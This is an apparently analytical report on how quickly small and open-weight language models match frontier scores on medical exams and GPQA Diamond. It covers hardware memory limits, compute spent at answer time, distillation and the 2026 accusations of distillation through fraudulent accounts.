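Meerkat-7B was trained on exam-style questions drawn from the same 18 textbooks that Jin and colleagues had collected when they built MedQA. They chose those books because students use them to prepare for the USMLE. When two doctors checked 100 questions from MedQA's development set, they found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 percent of them. Meerkat-7B could therefore benefit from this training without seeing the test questions. This makes its MedQA score a poor guide to how it handles medicine that the exam leaves out.

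### Medical training or a newer general model

Training on medical text made a large difference when general models were weak. Bolton and colleagues compared BioMedLM with GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model of the same size and similar design trained on general English text. BioMedLM scored 50.3 percent on MedQA, and GPT-Neo scored 37.7 percent.

By 2024, raw medical text no longer gave that advantage. Kim and colleagues found that the general-purpose Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B all beat Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B after the same exam training. They suspect that the general models had already been trained on a lot of biomedical literature.

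Google's results show that medical training can still help a given model. Gemma 3 4B, a general model, failed MedQA with 50.7 percent. MedGemma 4B, its medically trained counterpart, scored 13.7 points higher. At 27 billion parameters, the gain was 10.4 points for a single run.

But general models improve quickly enough to overtake such a gain. General models of about this size gained 24 points in the 20 months between Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024 and Qwen 3.5 9B in March 2026. At that pace, they would take about 11 months to gain the 13.7 points that medical training gave MedGemma 4B. This estimate is rough because it rests on two models from different companies, but it is consistent with a direct comparison in Google's own tests. The general-purpose Qwen3-VL 4B scored 76.8 percent, while MedGemma 1.5 4B, the updated medical model, scored 69.1 percent.

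Specialised training brought the small-model pass forward only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no medical tuning, came out three months after Meerkat-7B and scored 67.5 percent in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. Without Meerkat, the lag for small models would have been at most 19 months instead of 16.

Among larger models, medical models only sometimes outscore general ones. *Sage-Med* (2026) gives 93.8 percent for Baichuan-M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, and 79.2 for the much larger general model DeepSeek-V3.2. Another medical model in the same comparison, AntAngelMed, scored 75.3. DeepSeek's next general model, V4 Flash, scored 94.0 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, which used different settings.

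Medical tuning may also raise a model's score on one exam while lowering it on others. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compares MedGemma 27B with Gemma 3 27B on 2,595 official questions from twelve years of Spain's entrance exam for specialist training. MedGemma, the medically tuned version, was less overconfident but also less accurate. On MedQA, the same kind of tuning had raised the score by 10 points or more.

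### How far the pass carries over to other medical tests

Small models lose more accuracy than large ones when medical exam questions are asked without answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on the same questions from MedQA and two similar exams, with and without the options. Without them, the average score fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Part of that drop is probably due to the grading, because a "which of the following" question can have several reasonable answers without its list, and the graders accepted only one. That problem affects large and small models alike, but the gap between them still grew for all six companies. Each company's larger model beat its smaller one by 10.1 points on average with the options and by 13.4 without them.

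Newer questions have a similar effect. MedBullets is a set of about 300 USMLE-style questions that appeared online from April 2022 onward. The six larger models scored 7.7 points lower on it than on MedQA, and the six smaller ones scored 12.3 points lower. Qwen 3.5 9B trails GPT-5.6 Luna by less than three points on MedQA but by almost 12 on MedBullets. The older questions may have been in the training data, which is known as contamination, or MedBullets may be harder.

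The gap between the models is much wider on MedXpertQA, a much harder exam than MedQA. On its text questions, Google reports 78.2 percent for its closed Gemini 3 Pro, 21.8 for MedGemma 27B and between 14 and 18 for three models with 4 billion parameters. MedGemma 27B trails Gemini 3 Pro by 56 points on this exam, compared with ten points on MedQA. Measuring the lag only on MedQA therefore makes a model of this size appear to have nearly caught up, when it is still far behind on more difficult medical questions.

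A model that passes in English can also fail in another language. *HealMed* (2026) reports that the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3 percent on MedQA in English, 69.3 in Swahili and 34.7 in Zulu. The scores are multiples of 1.33 points, which suggests that each language had only 75 questions, but a 50-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

Small models have made less progress in writing answers to patients' questions than in exam scores. Kim and colleagues used 201 everyday medical questions for which doctors had listed the points a good reply should contain. Meerkat-7B covered 70.3 percent of the essential points, and GPT-3.5 covered 71.4 percent. Meerkat-7B also contradicted the doctors slightly more often, even though it had beaten GPT-3.5 by 17 points on MedQA. The larger Meerkat-70B came close to GPT-4 on 38 difficult published cases, with 21 correct diagnoses to GPT-4's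 21.8. Readers of the medical journal that published the cases averaged 13.8.

Clinical work also involves deciding what to ask. AgentClinic turns MedQA cases into simulated consultations in which the model has to gather the facts itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that diagnostic accuracy there can fall below a tenth of its original level.

The broadest recent comparison of open and closed models on clinical decisions is about cancer. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a test of 2,005 decisions, with 1,586 that follow American treatment guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. The models answered in a fixed format so that a program could score every decision in the same way, whereas some earlier tests, such as HealthBench, grade a model's written reply against a list of criteria. Two cancer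 specialists checked samples of the scoring and largely agreed with it.

| Model | Release | Weights | Guideline decisions | Colorectal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Open | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Open | 32.2% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 30.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Open | 27.7% | 20.6% |
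| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | Closed | 15.8% | 19.7% |

Open-weight models show hardly any lag here. On the guideline decisions, GLM-5 was statistically tied with GPT-5.5, which came out two months later, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly ahead. But the scoring rewards caution, since the right answer is often to stop and request a missing test result. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other models, so they lost points for reasons that have little to do with medical knowledge. The colorectal cases are even weaker evidence, because answers are marked against what the treating doctors did and journals tend to publish unusual cases.

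The nine models in the study all failed on the same 42 percent of the decisions, so the open-weight models have caught up on a task that no model does well. Zhang and colleagues tested only flagship models. For a model that fits on one graphics card, the best available evidence on clinical ability still comes from the altered and harder exams on which small models fall furthest behind.

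## Dating when models that fit on one graphics card matched graduate science scores

On graduate science questions, models small enough for one consumer graphics card have taken roughly four to eleven months to match frontier scores. Most of the dates come from an August 2025 study by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. They compared the best open-weight models that fit on one such card with the best models of any kind. They used four measures: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and LM Arena, which rates models by users' preferences among their answers.

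For each measure, Somala and Emberson fitted one straight line to the leading frontier scores over time and another to the leading small-model scores, then averaged the distance between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LM Arena. They summarise this range as 6 to 12 months.

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Intelligence Index included both exams. LM Arena is the only measure without a fixed set of questions, and its lag is the longest. That fits the study's warning that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in everyday use than on exams. The gap on LM Arena was closing, however, with small models gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80.

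### How memory and precision set the size limit

A graphics card runs a model at full speed only if everything fits in the card's own memory. Besides the weights, the card has to hold a cache of intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so far, plus some working space for the software:

memory = weights + cache + overhead

Epoch AI assumes the user compresses the weights to four bits each, which in practice takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter. The cache for 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte), and overhead takes another 2 gibibytes. Nvidia's RTX 4090 card has 22.4 gibibytes of memory, which leaves 13.8 for the weights, or about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes, enough for about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI therefore sets the limit at 28 billion parameters for the period when the 4090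 was the best consumer card, and at 40 billion afterwards.

Numerical precision affects the limit more than the choice of card does. At two bytes per parameter, the same calculation gives about 7 billion parameters for the 4090 and 11 billion for the 5090. Compression seems to lower GPQA Diamond scores very little. According to LM Market Cap's *Gemma-4-31B-IT-NVFP4*, Nvidia's four-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 84.05 percent and the uncompressed model scored 84.3 percent, a difference of about half a question.

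Long answers also use memory. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would need 15 gibibytes at that length. That would leave room on a 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for the 32-billion-parameter models that first crossed 50, 60 and 70 percent.

Newer designs have largely removed this problem. Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, needs a cache that grows with the length of the text in only 16 of its 64 layers. Based on its published dimensions, the cache for 20,000 tokens takes up about 0.6 gibibytes at one byte per number.

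### The crossings on GPQA Diamond

The first four rows of this table come from Epoch AI's data, except for o1-preview, whose score OpenAI published.

| Threshold | First frontier model | First open-weight model of 40 billion parameters or fewer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | GPT-4 Preview (42%), 6 November 2023 | Qwen2.5-32B (47%), 17 September 2024 | 10.4 months |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (54%), 20 June 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (56%), 28 November 2024 | 5.3 months |
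| 60% | o1-mini (60%), 12 September 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (62%), 22 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 70% | o1-preview (73%), 12 September 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (74%), 15 July 2025 | 10.0 months |
| 80% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (84%), 25 March 2025 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (82%), 24 February 2026 | 11.0 months |
| 85% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version (85%), 5 June 2025 | Gemma 4 31B (86%), 2 April 2026 | At most 9.9 months |

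The lag at 70 percent is better measured as 10.0 months than 7.3, because anyone could already use o1-preview in September 2024. Epoch AI's list of frontier models leaves out o1-preview, so the first model on it above 70 percent is the full o1, which scored 75 percent and came out on 5 December 2024. Counting from that date gives the 7.3 months.

The first two small models in the table, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview, have about 33 billion parameters each, so they were too big for a consumer card when they came out under Epoch AI's own 2024 limit of 28 billion. The first model within that limit to cross either threshold in the data is Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 15 billion parameters and scored 57.5 percent on 12 December 2024. Using Phi-4 makes the lags 13.2 months at 40 percent and 5.7 months at 50 percent.

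The 13.2-month figure may be too high, because the data contain no GPQA Diamond score for Qwen2.5-14B, released in September. Phi-4 was the best downloadable model of any size in Epoch AI's own GPQA Diamond tests at the time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 27 times as many parameters as Phi-4, had scored 51 percent.

Slightly higher scores could also have changed several dates. GPT-4o scored 49 percent in May 2024, and about two more right answers would have brought it to 50 percent and lengthened the lag at that threshold to 6.5 months. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus scored 68.9 percent on 30 April 2025, eleven weeks before EXAONE 4.0 32B crossed 70. Most scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so any single lag could easily be off by a month or two.

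Disagreements about release dates matter less. In this study, Epoch AI dates o1 to 5 December and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March, while its index data gives 17 December and 31 March.

### When small models passed the human experts

The crossing at 60 percent is below both expert scores cited for GPQA, 65 percent and just under 70. The first small model in Epoch AI's data to pass the lower score was EXAONE-Deep-32B, from the AI research arm of the South Korean company LG. It scored 66.1 percent on 19 March 2025, 6.2 months after o1-preview. EXAONE 4.0 32B clearly passed the higher score in July. The crossings at 70, 80 and 85 percent are all above both expert scores.

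Much of the unevenness in the series comes from OpenAI's releases of 12 September 2024, when o1-preview raised the frontier from 54 to 73 percent. The lags at 60, 65 and 70 percent therefore all start on that date. Small models reached 60 percent after 4.3 months, 65 percent after 6.2 months and 70 percent after 10.0 months. The increase is not evidence that small models were falling behind, because the three lags are stages of a single catch-up.

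The lags at 50 and 60 percent were both short, but learning to reason at length made almost no difference to the lag at 50 percent. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, crossed that threshold only two weeks before Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model and has fewer than half the parameters.

The effect is much clearer at 60 percent. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's reasoning to produce R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which scored 62 percent. Alibaba's own chat version had scored 47, so the score rose 15 points in four months with no increase in model size.

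The full R1 crossed 70 percent on 20 January 2025, and a model that fits on one card first did so on 15 July. The size limit therefore added an estimated delay of almost six months at this threshold, compared with open-weight models of any size.

### Crossing 80 percent

When Epoch AI published its study, the best small model scored 74 percent, and no small model had matched the 80 percent threshold almost five months after a frontier model reached it. Epoch AI had not repeated the study by late November 2026, so the later dates come from developers and separate test runs.

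The earliest model reported to pass 80 percent on GPQA is Nanbeige4-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters and comes from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), a report on its successor, lists scores of 82.2 percent for the November 2025 version and 83.8 for the successor. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about ten times the size, scored 68.4 in the same comparison. If the November score is right, the lag behind frontier models at 80 percent was between seven and eight months.

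The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model on 23 trillion tokens, roughly 7,700 per parameter and about nine times the ratio for Phi-3-mini. The laboratory then trained the model on about 30 million worked problems and on the outputs of its own larger reasoning model. Scores on GPQA Diamond kept rising as the number of worked problems grew from half a million to 35 million, with data quality held constant.

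Outside evidence on the Nanbeige scores is mixed. A user on Hugging Face reported that the later Nanbeige4.2-3B got only 70 to 75 percent on GPQA, with a lot of repetition in its answers. The developers replied that they could reproduce their result with the published settings. The Kaitchup's *Nanbeige4.1* reports a contamination check in which the successor scored 40.9 on GPQA, and argues that a heavily contaminated model would have scored around 80. That makes memorised answers less likely, but it doesn't confirm the 82.2 score.

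The safer date is 24 February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* reports that the version Alibaba hosts scored 82 percent on GPQA Diamond. The February release date gives a lag of 11.0 months.

A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, was days behind. Qwen released it on 2 March, and the blog survival8 (2026) lists its score as 81.7 percent. At the 60 percent threshold, LG's 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE-Deep scored 62.6 percent in March 2025, eight weeks after R1-Distill-Qwen-32B crossed. If the developers' scores are accurate, cutting the size limit from 40 billion parameters to 10 billion adds less than two months to the lag at either threshold.

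### Gemma 4 31B and its successors

Gemma 4 31B came out on 2 April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gives both it and Alibaba's slightly older Qwen3.5 27B a score of 86 percent, so the lag at 85 percent is 9.9 months or a little less. Google's previous model of about this size, Gemma 3 27B, had no reasoning mode and scored 42.4 percent a year earlier, according to Google DeepMind.

This crossing is less certain than the others. Google reports 84.3 percent for Gemma 4 31B, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI measured only 76 percent for an open-weight model that Google released the same day. That model must be one of the two larger Gemma 4 models, since Google reports less than 60 percent for the smaller ones. However, Alibaba's next model of this size, Qwen3.6-27B, supports a date in April. It was released on 22 April, and Qwen reports a score of 87.8 percent.

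Qwen3.8-27B followed on 14 August with 89.2 percent, about two questions short of 90. Qwen's comparison also gives 83.5 percent for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model Meta had released four days earlier, and 91.3 percent for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Keenable's *Nine released variants clear all four filters*, an automated survey of model pages, lists the 35-billion-parameter Darwin-35B-A3B-Opus at exactly 90.0 percent. That score comes from the model's own page and is too close to 90 to date when models that fit on one graphics card passed that mark.

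Because GPQA Diamond is now too easy for frontier models, the Progress Index is a better measure of the current lag. The leading models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* are Nanbeige4.3-33B, released in October 2026, with 306 points, and Qwen3.8 27B, with 303. Raschka's dates imply that closed models had reached 323 points by 9 June, so on 3 December small models were at least 5.8 months behind. At the frontier's recent pace of 93 points a year, closed models would have reached 306 points about two months before 9 June. That makes the lag about eight months, which is within Epoch AI's range from the year before.

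The choice of tests still makes a large difference. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). On version 5, which relies more on private tests, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger open-weight model, lost only nine points on version 5.

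### Trading size for computation at answer time

Every token that a reasoning model writes before it answers adds about two operations per active parameter, so the cost of an answer is roughly

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

A developer can therefore spend the same computation on a large model that writes few tokens or a small one that writes many. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports how many tokens several models wrote while taking the whole April 2026 version of the Intelligence Index. The last column applies the formula to those counts and leaves out the computation used to read the questions.

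| Model | Reasoning mode | Index score | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | On | 42 | 98 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 39 | 39 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 37 | 25 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | On | 37 | 100 million | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 32 | 7.1 million | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | On | 31 | 73 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |

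Gemma 4 31B without reasoning and Gemma 4 26B-A4B with reasoning get almost the same score. The 26B-A4B model has about an eighth of the active parameters but generated ten times as many tokens, so the total computation is similar. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B with reasoning matches the score of Qwen3.5 27B without it, using less than half the operations.

Extra reasoning is much less effective at making up for missing facts. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 with reasoning on. GPT-5 at medium effort, which had the same Intelligence Index score, scored −10.

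A small model now loses only a few points on GPQA Diamond when reasoning is switched off. Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis data, gives 82.9 percent for Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning off. Qwen reports 87.8 percent with reasoning on. A small model had therefore crossed 80 percent without its reasoning mode by 22 April 2026, at most 12.9 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model can still write out some working with the mode off. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.5 27B wrote more than three times as many tokens as Gemma 4 31B when both had reasoning off.

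On the Progress Index, which covers a broader set of tests, Qwen3.8 27B scores 262 with reasoning off and 303 at its highest effort setting. The frontier gains 93 points a year, so the 41-point difference shortens the model's lag by about five months. Qubrid, a vendor that republishes Artificial Analysis results, reports that the model used 160 million tokens on the Intelligence Index at the highest setting and 26 million with reasoning off.

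For someone with one graphics card, the main drawback of those extra tokens is the time they take. At 50 tokens a second, a 20,000-token answer takes almost seven minutes, and answering all 198 GPQA Diamond questions one after another at that length takes 22 hours.

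## Working out how much of the catch-up comes from a stronger model's outputs

Small and open-weight models catch up quickly partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a stronger model's outputs. The effect is clearest for small models. DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter student within two days of R1, and it scored above 60 percent on GPQA Diamond. For large open-weight models, distillation probably saves a few months, though this estimate is rough because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on.

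### Matching the teacher's probabilities

To predict the next word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. (The real units are tokens, but whole words make a simpler example.) In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's full list of probabilities. The conversion is

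probability of word i = e^(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the word's score and the sum runs over all the words. T is the temperature. Raising it above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely words have more influence on the training. The student's loss is

loss = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's, both at temperature T. The loss is zero when the two lists are identical. Multiplying by T² keeps the corrections about the same size at different temperatures.

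Suppose the text so far is "A cough and a runny nose usually mean a", and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 4 | 3 | 87% | 67% | 63% |
| virus | 2 | 0 | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| fracture | 0 | 1 | 2% | 9% | 23% |

At a temperature of 2, the loss is 4 × (0.038 + 0.136 − 0.085) = 0.36. Training then raises the student's scores for "cold" and "virus" and lowers its score for "fracture". Training on a web page that continued with "cold" would have lowered the scores for both other words, including the reasonable "virus". Unlike a single piece of text, the teacher's probabilities show how good each wrong answer is.

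This method needs the teacher's next-token probabilities and is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A company distilling its own large model has these probabilities, but outsiders usually don't. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, note that users of a closed model can send it any question but cannot see the probabilities.

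### Learning from the teacher's written answers

An outsider can still collect the teacher's text and train the student on that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this isn't distillation in the original sense, although most people now use the word for both methods. The steps are:

1. Gather questions in the subjects the student should learn.
2. Have the teacher answer each one, if possible with its reasoning written out.
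3. Throw out garbled answers, and often wrong ones too.
4. Train the student to predict the teacher's text token by token, as it would learn from any other text.

If the teacher in the example writes "cold", the student's loss is −ln 0.84 = 0.17, because the student gives that word a probability of 84 percent at a temperature of 1. If the teacher completes the sentence 100 times, it will write "cold" about 87 times and "virus" about 12 times. Enough sampled text therefore contains much the same information as the teacher's probabilities, but this takes many more examples.

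A student model learns more from a stronger model's written reasoning than from its answers alone. The answer to a multiple-choice question contains very little information, and the student can memorize it without learning how to find it. A written solution may be thousands of tokens long, and the student is trained to predict each one. Each step is also easier to predict from the previous step than the final answer is from the question alone. A student that has learned to write out such steps can do so on new questions, which lets it do more computation before it answers.

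In the Meerkat experiments, adding GPT-4's explanations to the training data raised MedQA scores by 7.5 points on average. This suggests that a closed model's reasoning is especially valuable to competitors, and developers often hide it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known distillation experiment is in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek and the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) both describe ordinary fine-tuning on written samples, so anyone with the same text could have trained the same models. Contrary to these descriptions, Epoch AI's article treats the six models as having had access to R1's probabilities.

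The table shows the four Qwen students. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 71.5% | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 62.1% | 72.6% | 94.3% |
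| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 59.1% | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 49.1% | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (for comparison) | Not published | 49.9% | 9.3% | 74.6% |

Alibaba's own chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model scores 49 percent on GPQA Diamond in the company's tests. Distillation therefore closed almost 60 percent of the gap to R1.

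The smallest student beat GPT-4o by 9 points on MATH-500, a mathematics exam, but scored only 9 points above guessing on GPQA Diamond, a science exam. On GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter student kept 80 percent of R1's margin over guessing, the 7-billion-parameter student kept 52 percent and the smallest kept 19 percent. This is probably because science questions require more facts, which very small models have little room to store.

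These scores don't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size, since small models score lower with or without a teacher. Separating them would require each student's score before distillation, which DeepSeek didn't list. The 14-billion-parameter student's score is also in doubt. Epoch AI lists it at 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, 11 points below DeepSeek's figure, although the two agree on the 32-billion-parameter student. If the lower score is right, the drop in scores among smaller students begins well above 7 billion parameters.

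DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without training on a stronger model's outputs. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, the model scored 55.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, 7 points below the distilled version, and 47.0 percent on AIME, almost 26 points below it.

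Smaller models did worse still. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But size wasn't the only obstacle. Another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, later scored 22.3 percent on the same exam after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's chat version.

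For a developer who already has a teacher, distillation gives a better small model for far less computation. The whole process doesn't take less computation, though, because someone first has to train the teacher with reinforcement learning. A developer can also use both methods, distilling a model first and then training it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek didn't do this with its distilled students, but expects that it would have raised their scores substantially.

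### s1 and its thousand examples

Most of those 800,000 examples may have been unnecessary, at least for science questions. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter chat model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 49.0 to 56.6 percent. It reached 59.6 percent when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop.

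The researchers started with about 59,000 questions. They removed badly formatted ones and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled from 50 subject areas, favoring long reasoning. Training on a random 1,000 of the well-formatted questions gave a score of 52.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 57.6 percent for the chosen set under the same settings. That difference could be chance, but training on a set selected only for variety gave clearly worse results on AIME than the chosen set did. Training on all 59,000 took over 50 times as much computing time as training on the chosen set and gave no significant improvement on any of the three exams.

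Only 53.6 percent of the answers in the chosen set were correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. They suspect that the base model had already learned to reason from its initial training text and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability.

A second version, s1.1, used reasoning from R1 and scored 63.6 percent in Epoch AI's data, slightly above the student that DeepSeek had trained on 800 times as many examples. The larger set seems to have helped on harder mathematics, since DeepSeek's student scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 and the original s1 scored 56.7 percent.

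If the base model already had the ability, most of the catch-up came from Alibaba's initial training, and the few examples of reasoning only completed it. That training text may also have included other models' outputs. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for one of its reinforcement learning tests because Alibaba had released it before the first reasoning model came out, so it could not have learned from such a model's reasoning. Newer base models are hard to test without any influence from another model's outputs.

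### Why imitation looked like a dead end in 2023

Two years earlier, distillation from a closed model had seemed mostly to change style. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online and on similar public material. In a blind comparison, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70 percent of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

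However, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from on MMLU, on a test of facts from Wikipedia or on a programming test, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. The imitation models had learned to write in ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers often missed their factual errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of copying closed ones.

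They also found that imitating one skill worked much better than imitating everything. When they trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers written to resemble the Wikipedia test, its score on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's.

By 2025, developers had better base models, trained on many more tokens. The text they used from stronger models had also changed, from everyday chat to long worked solutions. Models trained on R1's outputs learned from about 4 billion tokens of generated text by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with at most 150 million in 2023. But quantity can't be the main explanation, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples.

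The R1 results resemble the 2023 exception, because mathematics and science exams test one kind of skill. The old criticism still applies to factual knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are distilled, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

### The several-fold saving in compute

Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation could let a developer get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute. He guessed that this would only partly make up for the roughly tenfold compute disadvantage of many Chinese and open-weight developers. The evidence has three parts, and he calls it patchy.

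On GPQA Diamond, the R1 students matched ordinary Qwen models that had used several times more initial training compute, and on MATH they matched models that had used orders of magnitude more. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the subject. We can also infer little from it about a model that has to do everything well.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. The institute used distillation but also made other improvements, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

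OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its mini models, but judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. They still do almost as well on some tests. In head-to-head votes, users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. However, Ho acknowledges that the mini models do quite a bit worse on other benchmarks.

The three examples also measure different things. Olmo 3 used fewer training tokens, the mini models had fewer parameters, and neither saving converts easily into compute. None of the comparisons isolates distillation by training the same model with and without it. "Several-fold" is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

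A saving in compute can be turned into a delay by asking how long a developer would take to make it up in other ways:

delay = ln(saving) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with no new chips would need ln 3 / ln 6 = 0.61 years, or about seven months, to make up for losing a threefold saving. If the developer's compute also grew fourfold a year, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year and the delay would be about four months. On the same assumptions, losing a fivefold saving would mean a delay of six to eleven months.

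Distillation would then save developers about five to six months, which is as long as the whole current lag on broad public measures, so without it the lag might roughly double. This estimate is probably too high for closed models alone, because a developer who lost access to them could still distill from an open-weight model.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

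| Company | Alleged exchanges | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic traced the traffic through internet addresses, payment methods and request data that matched particular staff. It also reported that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would give a student model the steps that developers of closed models hide. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

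Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and did not publish the underlying records. It also acknowledges that companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a longer debate about when standard practice becomes fraud.

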